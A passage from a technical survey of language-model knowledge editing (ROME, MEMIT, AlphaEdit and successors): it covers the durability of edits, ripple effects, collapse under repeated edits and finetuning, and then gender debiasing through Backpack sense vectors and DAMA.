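| MEMIT with the true covariance | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Projection onto the rare direction | 1 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.56 |

The projection fully protects the common key. But some old keys lie along the rare direction, and the edit changes their outputs more than it would under ROME's rule, so the average damage is slightly higher.

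BetaEdit keeps the projection and puts the penalty for disturbing old keys back inside it:

$$\Delta_t = R_tK_t^\top P_t\,\big(\lambda_2 I + (K_tK_t^\top + C^{(t)})P_t\big)^{-1}, \qquad C^{(t)} = \lambda_1K_0K_0^\top + \sum_{i<t}K_iK_i^\top$$

The matrix $C^{(t)}$ covers earlier edits as well as the original knowledge. Liu and colleagues also compute the projection from it, and refresh it only about every 1,000 edits to save time. According to *FedAlphaEdit* (2026), two other recent methods extend the projection to long series of edits: EvoEdit updates the null space as edits accumulate, and LOKI works without a stored history.

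Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, return to MEMIT's objective with one weight, $\lambda_1$, on new facts and another, $\lambda_2$, on old ones. As $\lambda_1$ grows without limit, the new facts become exact constraints, as in ROME and its batch version EMMET. As $\lambda_2$ grows without limit, the update retreats into the null space, as in AlphaEdit. They then derive a rule for adding one fact at a time that gives the same matrix as editing all the facts together. Written in terms of the target value $v$, it is

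$$W_{j+1} = W_j + \lambda_1\,(v - W_jk)\,k^\top A_{j+1}^{-1}, \qquad A_{j+1} = A_j + \lambda_1kk^\top$$

with $A_0 = \lambda_2K_0K_0^\top$. The factor $v - W_jk$ means that each step adds only the part of the target that earlier edits have not already supplied. Keys and targets must come from the original model, so whoever applies the edits has to keep a copy of it. Under the paper's assumptions, the total change to the weights stays below a fixed limit however many edits follow, whereas the bound grows in proportion to their number for methods that ignore past edits. The equivalence to batch editing is guaranteed only when the edits to different layers are independent of one another, which is not the case in MEMIT's usual layer-by-layer procedure.

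Other successors keep the central equation but change its inputs or where they apply it. R-ROME uses the averaged key consistently throughout ROME's formula, which makes repeated edits more stable. PMET optimises the outputs of attention and feed-forward layers together when it computes the target. *MetaKE* (2026) describes a version of AlphaEdit that edits only a few layers at the boundary of the usual range. It also describes SPHERE, which tries to keep the directions of the neurons' weights evenly spread.

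All of these rules tie a fact to one key at the end of a subject's name, which suits short answers such as "Paris" better than a paragraph of new information. *DynEdit* (2026) summarises two methods for longer texts. UnKE adjusts all the parameters of one layer to fit the whole passage, rather than relying on a single token position. AnyEdit cuts the passage into chunks and edits the last token of each in turn.

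## Whether edits to dense transformers last, and what they damage

The original tests of ROME and MEMIT mostly compared the probabilities of two candidate answers right after an edit. But a user needs a corrected model to write the new answer when asked in ordinary words, get the consequences of the edit right, and leave other facts unchanged, and to keep doing so after a thousand further edits or a round of finetuning.

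### Writing the new answer

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested editing as a way to correct real mistakes. They built a dataset, QAEdit, from three existing question-answering datasets and edited each model only on questions it had got wrong. When they made one edit at a time with six methods, Llama-2-7b-chat answered an average of 38.5% of the questions correctly, whereas earlier papers had reported about 96%. Most of the gap came from differences in testing. On zsRE, accuracy across models and methods averaged 95.6% under the usual test and 43.8% under a realistic one.

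The usual test of an edit relies on teacher forcing. The evaluator feeds the tokens of the correct answer into the model and checks at each position whether the model would have predicted the next one. A mistake on the first token can't affect the second, because the model is given the correct first token either way. The test also stops at the length of the correct answer and gives credit for each matching token. Suppose a model predicts each token correctly 90% of the time, given the correct preceding tokens. It scores 90% under teacher forcing, but it writes a five-token answer without error only $0.9^5 \approx 59\%$ of the time.

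Yang and colleagues varied these conditions on Llama-3-8b with 3,000 of their questions. Each row in this table keeps the changes from the rows above it. ROME here refers to the corrected version, R-ROME, and WISE is a method that stores edits in a separate copy of some weights.

| Change to the test | Finetuning | ROME | MEMIT | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: same prompt as in editing, teacher forcing | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 90.8 |
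| Task instructions come before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 83.8 |
| The model writes its own answer, cut at the correct length | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 59.2 |
| A language model judges the whole answer | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 48.2 |
| The model decides where to stop | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 10.8 |

The last change lowers the success rate the most. Edited models often gave the right answer and then kept going, repeating "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" several times or adding that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd. A reader would still find the right name in the repeated answer, so part of the drop reflects the form of the answers more than what the models know. The unedited model had got all these questions wrong, so a success rate of 55% is still a large gain.

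Rewording the questions lowers the scores further. When Llama-3-8b generated text freely, ROME's edits succeeded on 69.1% of the original QAEdit questions and 57.0% of the reworded ones. On CounterFact, ROME scored only 42% to 47% on paraphrases in three models, even under the lenient test. The much higher paraphrase scores in the original papers came from older models and a lower standard for success.

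An edit can fail when the fact is tested in a different format. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, edited facts as zsRE questions and then tested them as sentences to complete, and the model failed in about 70% of cases. After one ROME edit, GPT-2 XL answered a question about Martha Neumark's date of birth with "1904", as intended, but completed "Martha Neumark was born on" with a date in 1869.

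Editors that train on a whole passage have a related weakness. In *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026), the edited models recall facts from late in the passage poorly unless the prompt includes the preceding text. *CRANE* (2026) reports further failures in multimodal models that reason in writing before they answer, which the usual scores don't detect because they don't evaluate the reasoning. Some newer work has changed its tests accordingly, and *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) treats free writing as a core measure.

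### Facts that follow from the edit

If Lionel Messi joins a new team, he probably also plays in a new league and lives in a new country. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call such consequences ripple effects, and built a benchmark, RippleEdits, to test them. One of their edits gives the musician Prince a new brother. They then ask about consequences such as these:

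- Logical generalisation: Prince is also the new brother's sibling.
- Composition: the model can name the profession of Prince's sibling, or the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince.
- Aliases: the edit also holds for "Prince Roger Nelson".

Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had succeeded, and only follow-up questions that the model could answer before the edit. Even so, ROME, MEMIT and MEND averaged 38% to 66% accuracy, depending on the model and the group of facts. They did well on aliases, with at least 86.8% accuracy in every setting. ROME on GPT-2 XL got 26.5% of the logical consequences right and about 38% of the two-step questions. ROME did worse with well-known subjects, which have more connected facts to update. On GPT-J, its accuracy on logical consequences was 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones.

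When a ROME edit to the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA failed to update connected facts, it usually still changed the model's answers about them. In a sample of 200 such failures, the model wrote something like "unknown" in 45%, gave a wrong object or unrelated text in 34.5%, and gave its old answer in 20.5%.

Larger models handled ripple effects better, but newer editors have not solved the problem. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) found that models edited with ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit often recalled the new fact but struggled to use it in reasoning questions, especially when they had to write out the steps. Ordinary finetuning on the facts had the same weakness. Training on questions that require reasoning with the new facts beat the best baseline by 10%, 90% and 20% on three datasets, but someone has to write or generate those questions,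 which takes much more work than supplying the single sentence ROME needs. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) also reports very low scores on logically related facts after finetuning three sizes of GPT-2.

### Changes to facts that should stay the same

RippleEdits also includes facts about the same subject that the edit should leave alone, such as the name of Prince's mother. GPT-2 XL had answered all of these correctly before editing, but got only 37.6% right after ROME edits. MEMIT did little better, at 39.1%. The update rule helps explain this, because its key represents the subject without the relation, so the new value enters the residual stream for any question about that subject. ROME's KL term guards against this on only one prompt.

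Edits also change the model's answers about other subjects. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) summarises a finding by Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues that putting text related to the edit before an unrelated prompt shifts the edited model's answer towards the edit's target. The standard neighbourhood prompts contain no such text, so they don't test for this shift. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes unwanted changes mainly to facts being close together in the model's internal representations. Two facts can be close there without a connection a person would notice, so a hand-picked list of neighbours will miss some of the damage.

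*Long-form evaluation of model editing* (2024) reports that ROME changed many more of the surrounding facts in a passage than MEND or finetuning did, a difference that had not shown up in short question-and-answer tests. Some of these changes are legitimate, because editing a fact should also change the facts that follow from it. Contradictions between passages from the same edited model are harder to excuse.

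However, low specificity scores do not always mean damage, and they are hard to interpret without the unedited model's score. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) reports a standard specificity test of the unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a CounterFact dataset. The model scored 35.7% on one half of the data and 0% on the other, so an editor that preserved its behavior perfectly would score about 18% overall.

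### One edit that breaks the model

Yang and colleagues (2024) used ROME to teach GPT-J that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter. The edited model wrote incoherent text and did little better than guessing on three general tests. They then applied ROME to the CounterFact records one at a time, restoring the original model after each edit, and looked for jumps in perplexity on 50 ordinary sentences. A small number of these single edits had the same effect.

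The usual scores can miss such a collapse. After an edit that made Microsoft the manufacturer of Apple's program Motion, GPT-2 XL had a perplexity of 6,275 and scored 54.6% on PIQA, a test of physical common sense with two options per question. After a harmless edit about Vanderbilt University, its perplexity was 68 and its PIQA score was 70.8%. Yet the Motion edit passed its locality check, the Vanderbilt edit failed its own, and the measure of repetition was similar for both. Measuring perplexity on ordinary text takes little compute and can reveal this kind of failure. Yang and colleagues found that it tracks performance on general tasks.

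The cause turned out to be a fault in ROME's published code. Its update divides by $k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*$. Since $C$ is positive definite, this number is positive for any key other than zero. But the code used the key averaged over random openings, $\bar k$, in one place and the key of the bare subject, $k^u$, in the other:

$$(C^{-1}\bar k)^\top k^u$$

This product has no such guarantee. If the two keys differ enough, the product can come close to zero, and because it is the denominator of the update, the update becomes enormous. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, measured an average denominator of 0.04 for the collapsing edits in GPT-2 XL and 9.60 for normal ones.

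Nearly all the collapsing edits in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J had a one-token subject at the very start of the prompt. These models represent the first token of a text quite differently from later ones, so the bare key was very different from the averaged key. Using the averaged key throughout cut the worst perplexity in GPT-2 XL from 26,085 to 71, close to the unedited model's 69. With this change alone, only 5.2% of the edits worked, because the test prompts still began with the subject. When the testers put a random text in front, all the edits worked, although only 16.9% generalised to paraphrases. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) found the same fault independently, and its corrected version of ROME made 5,000 successive edits to GPT-J without a sudden collapse.

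### Wear from repeated edits

Gupta and colleagues used ROME to edit random sets of 1,000 CounterFact facts into a model, one fact at a time. At first nearly every edit succeeded, but the model slowly forgot earlier edits, its neighbourhood score fell, and it got worse at tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review. Then, between 100 and 1,000 edits, it suddenly lost almost everything. Any edit that triggered this collapse also broke an unedited model, which fits the fault in the code. With MEMIT, GPT-J lasted for about 1,400 edits and forgot about a third as many facts as with ROME. The edit at which it failed did no harm to an unedited model, so accumulated damage caused the failure.

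Overlap between keys explains the slow phase. Let $\delta_j$ be the change that edit $j$ makes to the layer's output at its own key, and $s_{1j}$ the share of it that reaches the key of the first edit. After $t$ edits, the first fact's output is off by

$$e_1(t) = \sum_{j=2}^{t} s_{1j}\,\delta_j$$

Suppose every change has length 1 and every share is 0.05. If the changes point in unrelated directions, 1,000 of them add up to an error of about $0.05 \times \sqrt{1000} \approx 1.6$, larger than the first edit. If they all point the same way, the error is 50.

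The sudden phase comes from a feedback loop in which larger weights produce larger outputs, so later edits can need larger corrections, which enlarge the weights again. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) derives conditions under which the norm of the edited matrix grows roughly exponentially, and its experiments match this. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026), the norm of one edited matrix in GPT-J rose from 106 to 20,947 over 10,000 edits.

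AlphaEdit slows this process because it also protects the keys of earlier edits. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu and colleagues prove that the added weight after $t$ edits is at most $c\,(1 + \log t)$, where $c$ depends on the size of the keys and corrections. Under their own batch-equivalent rule, the limit stays at $c$. After 10,000 edits, AlphaEdit's limit is about ten times as high. Both limits assume that keys and corrections stay bounded, which stops being true as a model approaches collapse.

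AlphaEdit lasted longer than MEMIT in their tests on LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, but both had failed by about 2,000 edits made one at a time. *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) shows AlphaEdit's decline on one programming task. The model's solution was correct after 2,000 edits. After 4,000 it used "less than or equal to" where the task required "less than", and after 10,000 it produced almost nothing. The error at 4,000 edits is more worrying for a user because the code still looked right.

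Several methods from 2026 have pushed the collapse much further away. Liu and colleagues applied their version of MEMIT to Qwen3-8B and measured it as the CounterFact edits accumulated:

| Edits, one at a time | Success | Paraphrases | Locality | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98.8 | 54.4 | 11.3 | 72.5 |
| 5,000 | 95.7 | 51.6 | 9.9 | 72.5 |
| 10,000 | 91.3 | 49.0 | 8.8 | 70.5 |

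REVIVE, the method in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, protects the strongest directions of the weight matrix and remained effective over 20,000 edits to LLaMA3, made in groups of 100. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* proposes limiting the norm of the edited matrix, which delayed the decline by a factor of more than four on average. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) attributes the stability of another group of editors to a shared normalisation step, which keeps successive updates small and nearly at right angles to one another. Without that step, these editors collapse immediately. Trimming each update after computing it helps much less, and allowed only a few hundred more edits in tests by Liu and colleagues.

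These methods address wear but have made less difference to generalisation. After the first 1,000 edits to Qwen3-8B, before much wear could have set in, the edits worked on only 54.4% of CounterFact paraphrases. On zsRE they worked on 89.1% of paraphrases, and still on 84.5% after 10,000 edits, so the result depends heavily on the dataset.

### Finetuning after an edit

Developers often finetune a model for a new task after correcting it. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, tested 254 combinations of model, editor, number of edits and finetuning method. The finetuning data covered common-sense reasoning or multi-step questions and had nothing to do with the edits. They used full finetuning and two cheaper methods, including LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights frozen. These are some of their results on zsRE:

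| Edits | Before finetuning | After LoRA | After full finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, 10,000 on GPT-J | 96.6 | 66.5 | 89.4 |
| AlphaEdit, 10,000 on GPT-J | 89.8 | 50.0 | 74.6 |
| AlphaEdit, 1,000 on Llama 2 | 93.2 | 50.5 | 24.4 |

AlphaEdit's edits were usually the more fragile. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this is a side effect of its projection, which writes new facts into directions that ordinary text hardly uses. Later training can therefore overwrite those directions without raising the training loss.

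Finetuning doesn't reliably undo an edit either. One edit changed the model's answer about where the engraver Laurent Cars worked from Paris to Philadelphia, and after finetuning the model answered "London". On CounterFact, which has a lower standard for success, 97.8% of 10,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J still passed after full finetuning, compared with 99.1% before. A company therefore can't assume that finetuning a model from an untrusted source will remove malicious edits.

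It is unclear whether developers can protect edits by choosing which layers to finetune. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) found that finetuning erases edited facts more readily than facts from pretraining, and that freezing the edited layer helps preserve them. Cheng and colleagues report the opposite for 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 2. Edit success was 60.3% after they finetuned only the unedited layers, and 90.6% after they finetuned all layers. But in their main results for the same model, editor and number of edits, success after finetuning all layers was between 48.6% and 56.9%, which is lower than the 60.3% for finetuning only the unedited layers.

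### Prompts, retrieval and finetuning as alternatives

The simplest way to give a model a new fact is to put it in the prompt. Cohen and colleagues did this by starting each question with "Imagine that" and the new fact. On tests of ripple effects, this method beat ROME by more than 10 percentage points on GPT-NeoX and by 29 on LLaMA. Its failures were also milder, since the model declined to answer in 71% of 200 failures on LLaMA. Prompting can't damage the weights because it doesn't change them, but someone has to supply the right fact with every request.

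Retrieval automates that step. Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, collected 506,035 questions and answers from changes to the Wikidata knowledge base between February and July 2024. They tested five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their retrieval system stored every new question with its answer and put the two closest matches into the prompt. ROME, R-ROME and MEMIT collapsed within the first few hundred updates. WISE avoided collapse, but its accuracy fell back to that of the unedited model within 10,000 updates.

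Retrieval was almost perfect on the updates themselves because its memory contained the test questions. On reworded questions, which are a fairer test, it scored 78.6%. It took at most twice as long to answer. On questions that combine two new facts, it did hardly better than the model before any update. These questions leave out the name that links the two facts, and the system found both facts only 10% of the time. Even when it did, the models had trouble combining them.

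Continued finetuning does not slow the model's answers, so it is the closer alternative to a permanent edit. Thede and colleagues trained LoRA matrices on each batch of updates in turn. This beat the editing methods over the whole sequence and worked well for the first 100,000 updates, after which accuracy declined. Averaging each new set of matrices with the earlier ones, at a weight of 0.25, kept accuracy stable through all 500,000 updates. Thede and colleagues did not test AlphaEdit or the stabilised editors of 2026, so the comparison shows only that finetuning outlasts the older editors.

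Editing papers have often tested finetuning in a weak form. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) points out that their baselines usually train on one fact until the model has learned it and then move on to the next, so later facts overwrite earlier ones. Standard finetuning goes through the whole set repeatedly in small batches. Even the one-by-one version outlasted ROME and MEMIT in the realistic tests in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, by Yang and colleagues. After 1,000 sequential edits, three models finetuned this way still answered 23% to 53% of questions about the edited facts correctly, compared with 0.2% or less for ROME and MEMIT. But the finetuned models' accuracy on unrelated questions was only 0.4% to 20%, so they had lost most of their other knowledge.

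## Reducing gender bias with Backpack sense vectors

A stereotype about professions involves many subjects, whereas a wrong fact has one. After "The CEO believes that", a language model tends to give "he" a higher probability than "she", and after "The nurse believes that" it tends to do the reverse. The two prompts differ only in the profession word, which suggests that the bias comes from that word. Hewitt and colleagues designed the Backpack so that an editor can change what one word contributes to the predictions in every text where it occurs.

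### How a Backpack makes a prediction

A Backpack has $k$ sense vectors for every item $x$ in its vocabulary, written $C(x)_1, \dots, C(x)_k$. The English model has 16 for each of 50,257 items. Each vector captures some way a word helps to predict other words. The vectors are unlabeled and are not dictionary senses. A small feed-forward network computes all 16 from the word's embedding, the vector that the model stores for it. The network does not take the surrounding text as input, so a word has the same sense vectors in every context.

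The context enters only through the weights. A transformer with 124 million parameters reads the text, and a final attention step gives sense $s$ of the word at position $j$ a weight $\alpha_{sij}$ for predicting the token after position $i$. The weights are never negative, and for each sense they sum to one over the positions. The model then adds up the weighted vectors:

$$o_i = \sum_{j}\sum_{s=1}^{k} \alpha_{sij}\,C(x_j)_s$$

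It compares $o_i$ with the embedding $e_y$ of each vocabulary item $y$, so the logit of $y$ is

$$e_y^\top o_i = \sum_{j}\sum_{s=1}^{k} \alpha_{sij}\;e_y^\top C(x_j)_s$$

The product $e_y^\top C(x_j)_s$ does not depend on the context, so each sense has a fixed list of scores, one for each vocabulary item. The context multiplies the whole list by a single non-negative number. A sense that raises the logit of "she" in one text therefore cannot lower it in another. In a dense transformer, the same change to a word's vector may raise a logit in one text and lower it in another.

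The choice between two pronouns depends on their log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The softmax denominator cancels, which leaves

$$\log\frac{p(\text{he})}{p(\text{she})} = \sum_{j}\sum_{s=1}^{k} \alpha_{sij}\,g_s(x_j), \qquad g_s(x) = (e_{he} - e_{she})^\top C(x)_s$$

Suppose $g_s$ is 3.0 for one sense of "CEO". In a sentence where this sense has a weight of 0.3, it adds 0.9 to the log-odds, and where its weight is 0.1 it adds 0.3. Halving the sense vector halves both amounts.

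Removing the most gendered sense of a profession word may not remove all of the bias, because editing a sense vector does not change the transformer that computes each sense's weight. That transformer still takes "CEO" as input and may give more weight to other words' senses that favour "he".

### Reading a sense

One can read a sense by multiplying it by the embedding of every vocabulary item and sorting the results. For one sense of "science", the highest-scoring items include "fiction" and "literacy", and for another they include "replication" and "citation". The same feed-forward network produces the senses of all words, which may be why the sense with a given number often has a similar role for different words. Sense 12 gives high scores to related words, such as "culinary" and "delicious" for "tasty", and sense 3 gives them to likely next words, such as "cutter" for "pizza".

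Hewitt and colleagues inspected these lists and found that sense 10 of many stereotyped professions expresses the stereotype through pronouns. For "nurse", it raises the score of "She" by 11.6 and lowers that of "himself" by 13.4, before the context's weight scales these scores. For "developer", it lowers the score of "She" by 15.3 and also lowers the scores of "herself" and "her".

The lists also show some side effects of removing a sense. Sense 10 of "nurse" raises "professional" most, ahead of "She", and sense 10 of "developer" also lowers "corruption" and "HR", so removing either sense changes the logits of these words too. An editor can see this before making the edit, but a list of the most extreme scores covers only a few of the 50,257 vocabulary items.

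### Turning the sense down

The procedure has three steps:

1. Find the sense of the profession word that best separates "he" from "she", by reading the lists or by comparing the values of $g_s$.
2. Multiply that sense by a number below 1 wherever the word occurs. Zero removes it.
3. Measure the pronoun probabilities again, on prompts that played no part in choosing the number.

If the log-odds of "he" over "she" in a sentence are 1.5, "he" is $e^{1.5} \approx 4.5$ times as likely as "she". If the edited sense of the profession word contributes 0.9 of this, removing it lowers the log-odds to 0.6 and the ratio to $e^{0.6} \approx 1.8$. The remaining 0.6 comes from the profession word's other senses and from the other words in the sentence. Halving the sense instead of removing it lowers the log-odds to 1.05 and the ratio to 2.9.

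Hewitt and colleagues tested 40 professions in 13 prompts, such as "My CEO said that". Each prompt contained one profession and nothing else to indicate gender. They averaged the ratio of the likelier pronoun to the less likely one:

$$\text{bias ratio} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(\frac{p(\text{he})}{p(\text{she})},\ \frac{p(\text{she})}{p(\text{he})}\right)\right]$$

Taking the maximum first stops a male bias for "CEO" from cancelling a female bias for "nurse". A model with no preference scores 1.

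For comparison, they edited a 124-million-parameter transformer trained on the same text. They estimated the gender direction as the difference between the embeddings of "he" and "she", then removed the component along that direction from the profession's embedding. This null-space projection adapts an older method for word vectors. In both models, they also tried using five separate prompts to choose how much to remove for each profession.

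| Model and edit | Bias ratio | Share of excess removed |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, unedited | 7.02 | |
| Transformer, null-space projection | 6.72 | 5% |
| Transformer, tuned projection | 7.02 | 0% |
| Backpack, unedited | 4.34 | |
| Backpack, sense 10 removed | 2.88 | 44% |
| Backpack, tuned removal | 2.16 | 65% |

The percentages are shares of the excess over 1, because 1 is the lowest possible ratio. For full removal, the calculation is

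$$\frac{4.34 - 2.88}{4.34 - 1} = \frac{1.46}{3.34} \approx 44\%$$

As a plain fall in the ratio, the same edit achieves 34%, tuned removal 50% and projection 4%.

### Weaknesses of the comparison

The Backpack started with less bias than the transformer. More than half of the final gap between 6.72 and 2.16 existed before any edit, and Hewitt and colleagues have no strong hypothesis about why. Editing also contributed to the gap, since the Backpack lost more bias than the transformer even though it had less excess bias to lose.

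The choice of baseline is a bigger problem. Projection changes the profession's vector only at the input, so the transformer's layers can still recover the gender association from what remains of the word's meaning. The gender direction used for the projection also comes from a single pair of pronouns. The result shows that one simple method fails in a dense transformer, but not how well a method that acts on later layers would work.

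There are only 13 prompts, and they are similar. Two of them are "My CEO said that" and "My CEO said", and none has an earlier pronoun that the model should stay consistent with. An average of ratios also depends heavily on its largest values. For example, two prompts with ratios of 1 and 13 have the same average as two with ratios of 7. Hewitt and colleagues trained only one model of each kind at this size, and did not measure side effects of the debiasing beyond noting that "they" became slightly more likely.

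### Signed weights

The original Backpack can ignore a sense but cannot push against it. Skianis, Meladianos and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Backpack Language Models*, removed this restriction. For each sense, their model computes two sets of attention weights and subtracts one from the other:

$$A^s = \text{softmax}_1 - \lambda_s\,\text{softmax}_2$$

where $\lambda_s$ is a strength that the model learns for each sense. A weight can now be anything between $-\lambda_s$ and 1. In one example, a financial context moved the weight of the river sense of "bank" from −0.10 to −0.50, while the original Backpack could only leave its own river sense close to zero.

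The logits are still an exact weighted sum of sense vectors, but a sense no longer moves a given word's logit in the same direction in every context. Its scores stay the same, but a negative weight reverses their signs. In the 70-million-parameter model, 45% of the total weight was negative, and every sense had positive weights in some contexts and negative weights in others. An editor now also has to check the weight to know whether a gendered sense raises or lowers the logit of "he" in a given sentence.

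For debiasing, Skianis and colleagues chose the sense of each profession with the largest difference between its scores for "he" and "she". They tested 20 professions in six templates. One edit removed the sense. Another, which they call suppression, made its weight negative ($A \to -|A|$), so that the sense pushed against its own stereotype. They measured bias as the average absolute log-odds between "he" and "she", and collateral damage as the KL divergence over words that have nothing to do with gender. The table gives the bias, with the KL divergence in brackets:

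| Model | Unedited | Sense removed | Sense suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 70M | 1.14 | 0.98 (0.007) | 0.86 (0.030) |
| Differential, 70M | 1.77 | 1.58 (0.024) | 1.47 (0.095) |
| Original, 170M | 1.74 | 1.20 (0.052) | 1.19 (0.173) |
| Differential, 170M | 1.92 | 1.38 (0.015) | 1.16 (0.056) |
| Original, 350M | 1.29 | 0.96 (0.037) | 0.93 (0.233) |
| Differential, 350M | 1.49 | 1.16 (0.011) | 1.01 (0.042) |

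At 170 million parameters, suppression reduced gender bias by 39.7% in the differential Backpack, with a KL divergence of 0.056, and by 31.4% in the original Backpack, with a KL divergence of 0.173. Suppression therefore removed a larger share of the differential model's bias and did less than a third of the damage, as measured by KL divergence.

But the differential Backpack also started with more bias, and the two models ended at almost the same level, 1.16 and 1.19. Removing the sense from the original model instead of suppressing it can also bring its bias to 1.20, at a KL divergence of 0.052. At 350 million parameters, removing the sense from the original left less bias than suppressing it in the differential model, 0.96 compared with 1.01, and did slightly less damage. Signed weights allow a larger change for the same amount of damage, but these results don't show that they produce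 a less biased model.

At 70 million parameters, the order reverses: the original Backpack loses a larger share of its bias with less damage. Skianis and colleagues don't explain the reversal. They trained the 70-million-parameter models on Wikipedia text and the larger ones on web text, so the difference may not be due to size. The debiasing results come from one training run per model at each scale.

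Suppression can also overshoot. If a sense contributes $s$ to a log-odds bias of $b$, removing the sense leaves $b - s$, while reversing the sign of its weight leaves $b - 2s$. In the earlier example, reversal gives $1.5 - 1.8 = -0.3$, a ratio of 1.35 in favour of "she", which is closer to balance than the ratio of 1.8 left by removal. If the sense had contributed 1.3 of the 1.5, removal would have left a ratio of 1.2, and reversal a ratio of 3.0 in favour of "she". Reversal leaves less bias than removal only if the sense contributes less than two thirds of the original bias.

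The results for the original 170-million-parameter Backpack suggest that stronger edits overshoot in some sentences. Halving the sense lowered the average bias by 0.32. The log-odds in each sentence change in proportion to the edit, so removing the sense should have lowered the average by 0.64 and reversing it by 1.28, unless some sentences passed the point of balance. The actual reductions were 0.54 and 0.55. Reversal therefore reduced bias barely more than removal did, but it more than tripled the KL divergence. An editor who uses suppression needs to tune its strength for each word.

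Each of these edits changed perplexity on general text by less than 0.004, but damage confined to 20 professions might not show up in that average.

### Chinese characters and search results

Most Chinese names for professions have two or more characters, so a model that treats each character as a token has no sense vectors for the whole word. In *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models*, Sun and Hewitt (2023) tried editing single characters, such as the one for "arms" in the word for "soldier". They used the same kind of bias ratio to compare editing their 134-million-parameter Backpack with applying null-space projection to a 104-million-parameter transformer.

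| Word | Transformer | Transformer, projection | Backpack | Sense 15 halved | Sense 15 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier | 70.32 | 55.55 | 58.13 | 34.95 | 21.34 |
| Police | 20.93 | 20.47 | 23.62 | 14.90 | 9.47 |
| Actor | 6.58 | 6.19 | 4.92 | 4.50 | 4.13 |
| Teacher | 2.45 | 2.40 | 4.69 | 4.13 | 3.65 |

If a sense contributes a fixed amount to the log-odds, as the theory predicts, removing each half of it should divide the ratio by about the same factor. For "soldier", removing the first half divided the ratio by 1.66, and removing the second divided it by 1.64. The other three words show the same pattern.

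The edit removed over 60% of the excess for "soldier" and "police", but "he" and "she" still differed by a factor of 21 for "soldier" afterward. For "teacher", the edited Backpack remained more biased than the unedited transformer. Before editing, the Chinese Backpack was also more biased than the transformer on two of the four words, so Backpacks do not always start out less biased than transformers.

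Finding the right sense was harder than in English. Comparing scores for "he" and "she" pointed to sense 3, but reducing that sense helped with "police" and not with other words. Removing sense 15 from both characters of a word worked less well than removing it from one. Sun and Hewitt suggest that gender information may be spread over several senses in a model this small.

Afzali, Velae and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Gender Bias in Retrieval via a Backpack Architecture*, applied the idea to search. They finetuned the 170-million-parameter English Backpack to score how relevant a document is to a query. To find gendered senses, they compared the sense vectors of word pairs such as "man" and "woman" and chose the two senses in which the paired words' vectors came closest to pointing in opposite directions. They halved the weight of those two senses for every word in the text.

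Over 1,765 queries that did not mention gender, the imbalance between male and female words in the top ten results fell from 0.064 to 0.053, or about 17%. A standard measure of ranking quality fell from 0.334 to 0.325. A male skew on one query can cancel a female skew on another, so the imbalance figure may understate the bias that individual users see. Afzali and colleagues also trained a dense ranker of similar size, based on GPT-2, but reported only its ranking quality, so their results do not show how the two approaches compare on bias.

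Their ranker is less predictable than a standard Backpack because it passes the weighted sum through a small non-linear network before producing a score, so a sense no longer makes a fixed contribution. When Skianis and colleagues added a non-linear network after the sum in their language models, the calculated contribution of a sense typically differed from its real effect by more than 40%. Without it, the two agreed almost perfectly.

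*A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (2026) reports a related difficulty in an ordinary dense retriever. Adding a gender vector to the retriever's embeddings reduced the score gap between male and female documents, whichever way the vector pointed. In the late attention heads, the same components carried gender information and matched query terms, so steering them could also change which documents the retriever scores as relevant.

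### Debiasing a dense transformer

Dense models offer much stronger opponents than the projection in the Backpack experiments. Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2023), in *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation*, introduced DAMA, which edits the feed-forward weights of LLaMA models. They first used causal tracing to look for layers that carry stereotypes, and chose those in the upper middle of the network. For a set of biased prompts, they found the layer outputs that would make the model predict "he", "she" or "they", much as ROME finds the value for a new fact. A regression then identified the directions in each layer's output that were most closely tied to these pronouns. If $P_c$ is the projection onto those directions, the edited matrix is

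$$W' = (I - P_c)\,W$$

DAMA removes 256 directions from each of nine layers in the 7-billion-parameter model. The edit is permanent and doesn't change the model's size or speed.

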